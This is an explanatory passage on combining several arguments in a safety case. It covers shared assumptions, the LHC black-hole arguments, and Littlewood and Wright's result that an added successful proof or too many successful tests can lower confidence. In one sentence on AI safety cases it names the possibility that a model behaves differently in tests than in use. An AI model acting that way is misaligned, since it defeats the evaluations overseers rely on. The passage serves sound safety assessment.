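A team with two arguments gains very little from a third if an error in the specification could make all three fail. If the team instead investigates the specification and reduces the chance of an error there from 5% to 1%, the chance that both arguments fail falls to about 2%. The chance of danger may be lower still, because a system can be safe even when the arguments for its safety are wrong.

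The LHC arguments are partly independent in an unusually helpful way, because the second becomes stronger if the first fails. A black hole would lose its electric charge through a process that relies on very similar principles to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about those principles, black holes may not vanish, but they will probably keep their charge, and then the second argument applies.

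The second and third arguments, however, both assume that physicists know roughly how often cosmic rays strike stars and planets and what the collisions produce. If physicists were badly wrong about either, both arguments would be weaker. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They considered several previously unexamined ways nature might produce microscopic black holes. Extra sources like these could reduce reliance on any single source, but not on the astrophysics they all share.

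Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be very hard to achieve in safety cases for AI, but suggest that several diverse arguments might raise confidence there too. A developer would have to check that the arguments don't all depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. This should help expose shared assumptions, provided the second team doesn't borrow the first team's model.

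### When a second argument lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second argument can weaken a safety case even when that argument succeeds. They built a simplified probability model of a system that should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One argument relies on thousands of tests without a failure, so it depends on the test oracle, which tells a pass from a fail. The other relies on a proof that the program meets its specification, so it depends on the specification being right.

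In one example, each argument alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but still well above the 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would give. The result is very different in another example.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 successful tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

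The proof is good news by itself, but adding it to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

A proof can succeed because the specification is wrong. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the assessor thinks that perfect programs are very rare. Their figures imply that a program has less than a 1% chance of passing the proof if the specification is correct, and they cautiously assume that any program will pass if the specification is wrong. A pass is therefore over 100 times more likely with a wrong specification, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification almost always comes with a faulty test oracle, so the successful proof becomes a reason to distrust the tests.

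A teacher might reason the same way about a very hard exam. If a whole class gets full marks, the teacher may suspect that the questions leaked and begin to doubt the class's earlier results too.

Too many successful tests can also reduce confidence, even without a second argument. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a faulty oracle becomes a more likely explanation for the perfect record.

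Littlewood and Wright got these results by searching for numbers that produce strange cases. They concede that some beliefs in the first case look unrealistic, such as being nearly certain that the specification is correct before seeing any evidence. They take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence when each raised it alone, and they suspect that their model doesn't allow one.

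The mechanism is believable even if the numbers aren't, and a team can guard against it. If earlier versions of the program with known faults have failed the same proof method, then not every program would satisfy the specification, and a successful proof is much less suspicious. The team can test the oracle in the same way, by giving it results the team already knows are wrong.
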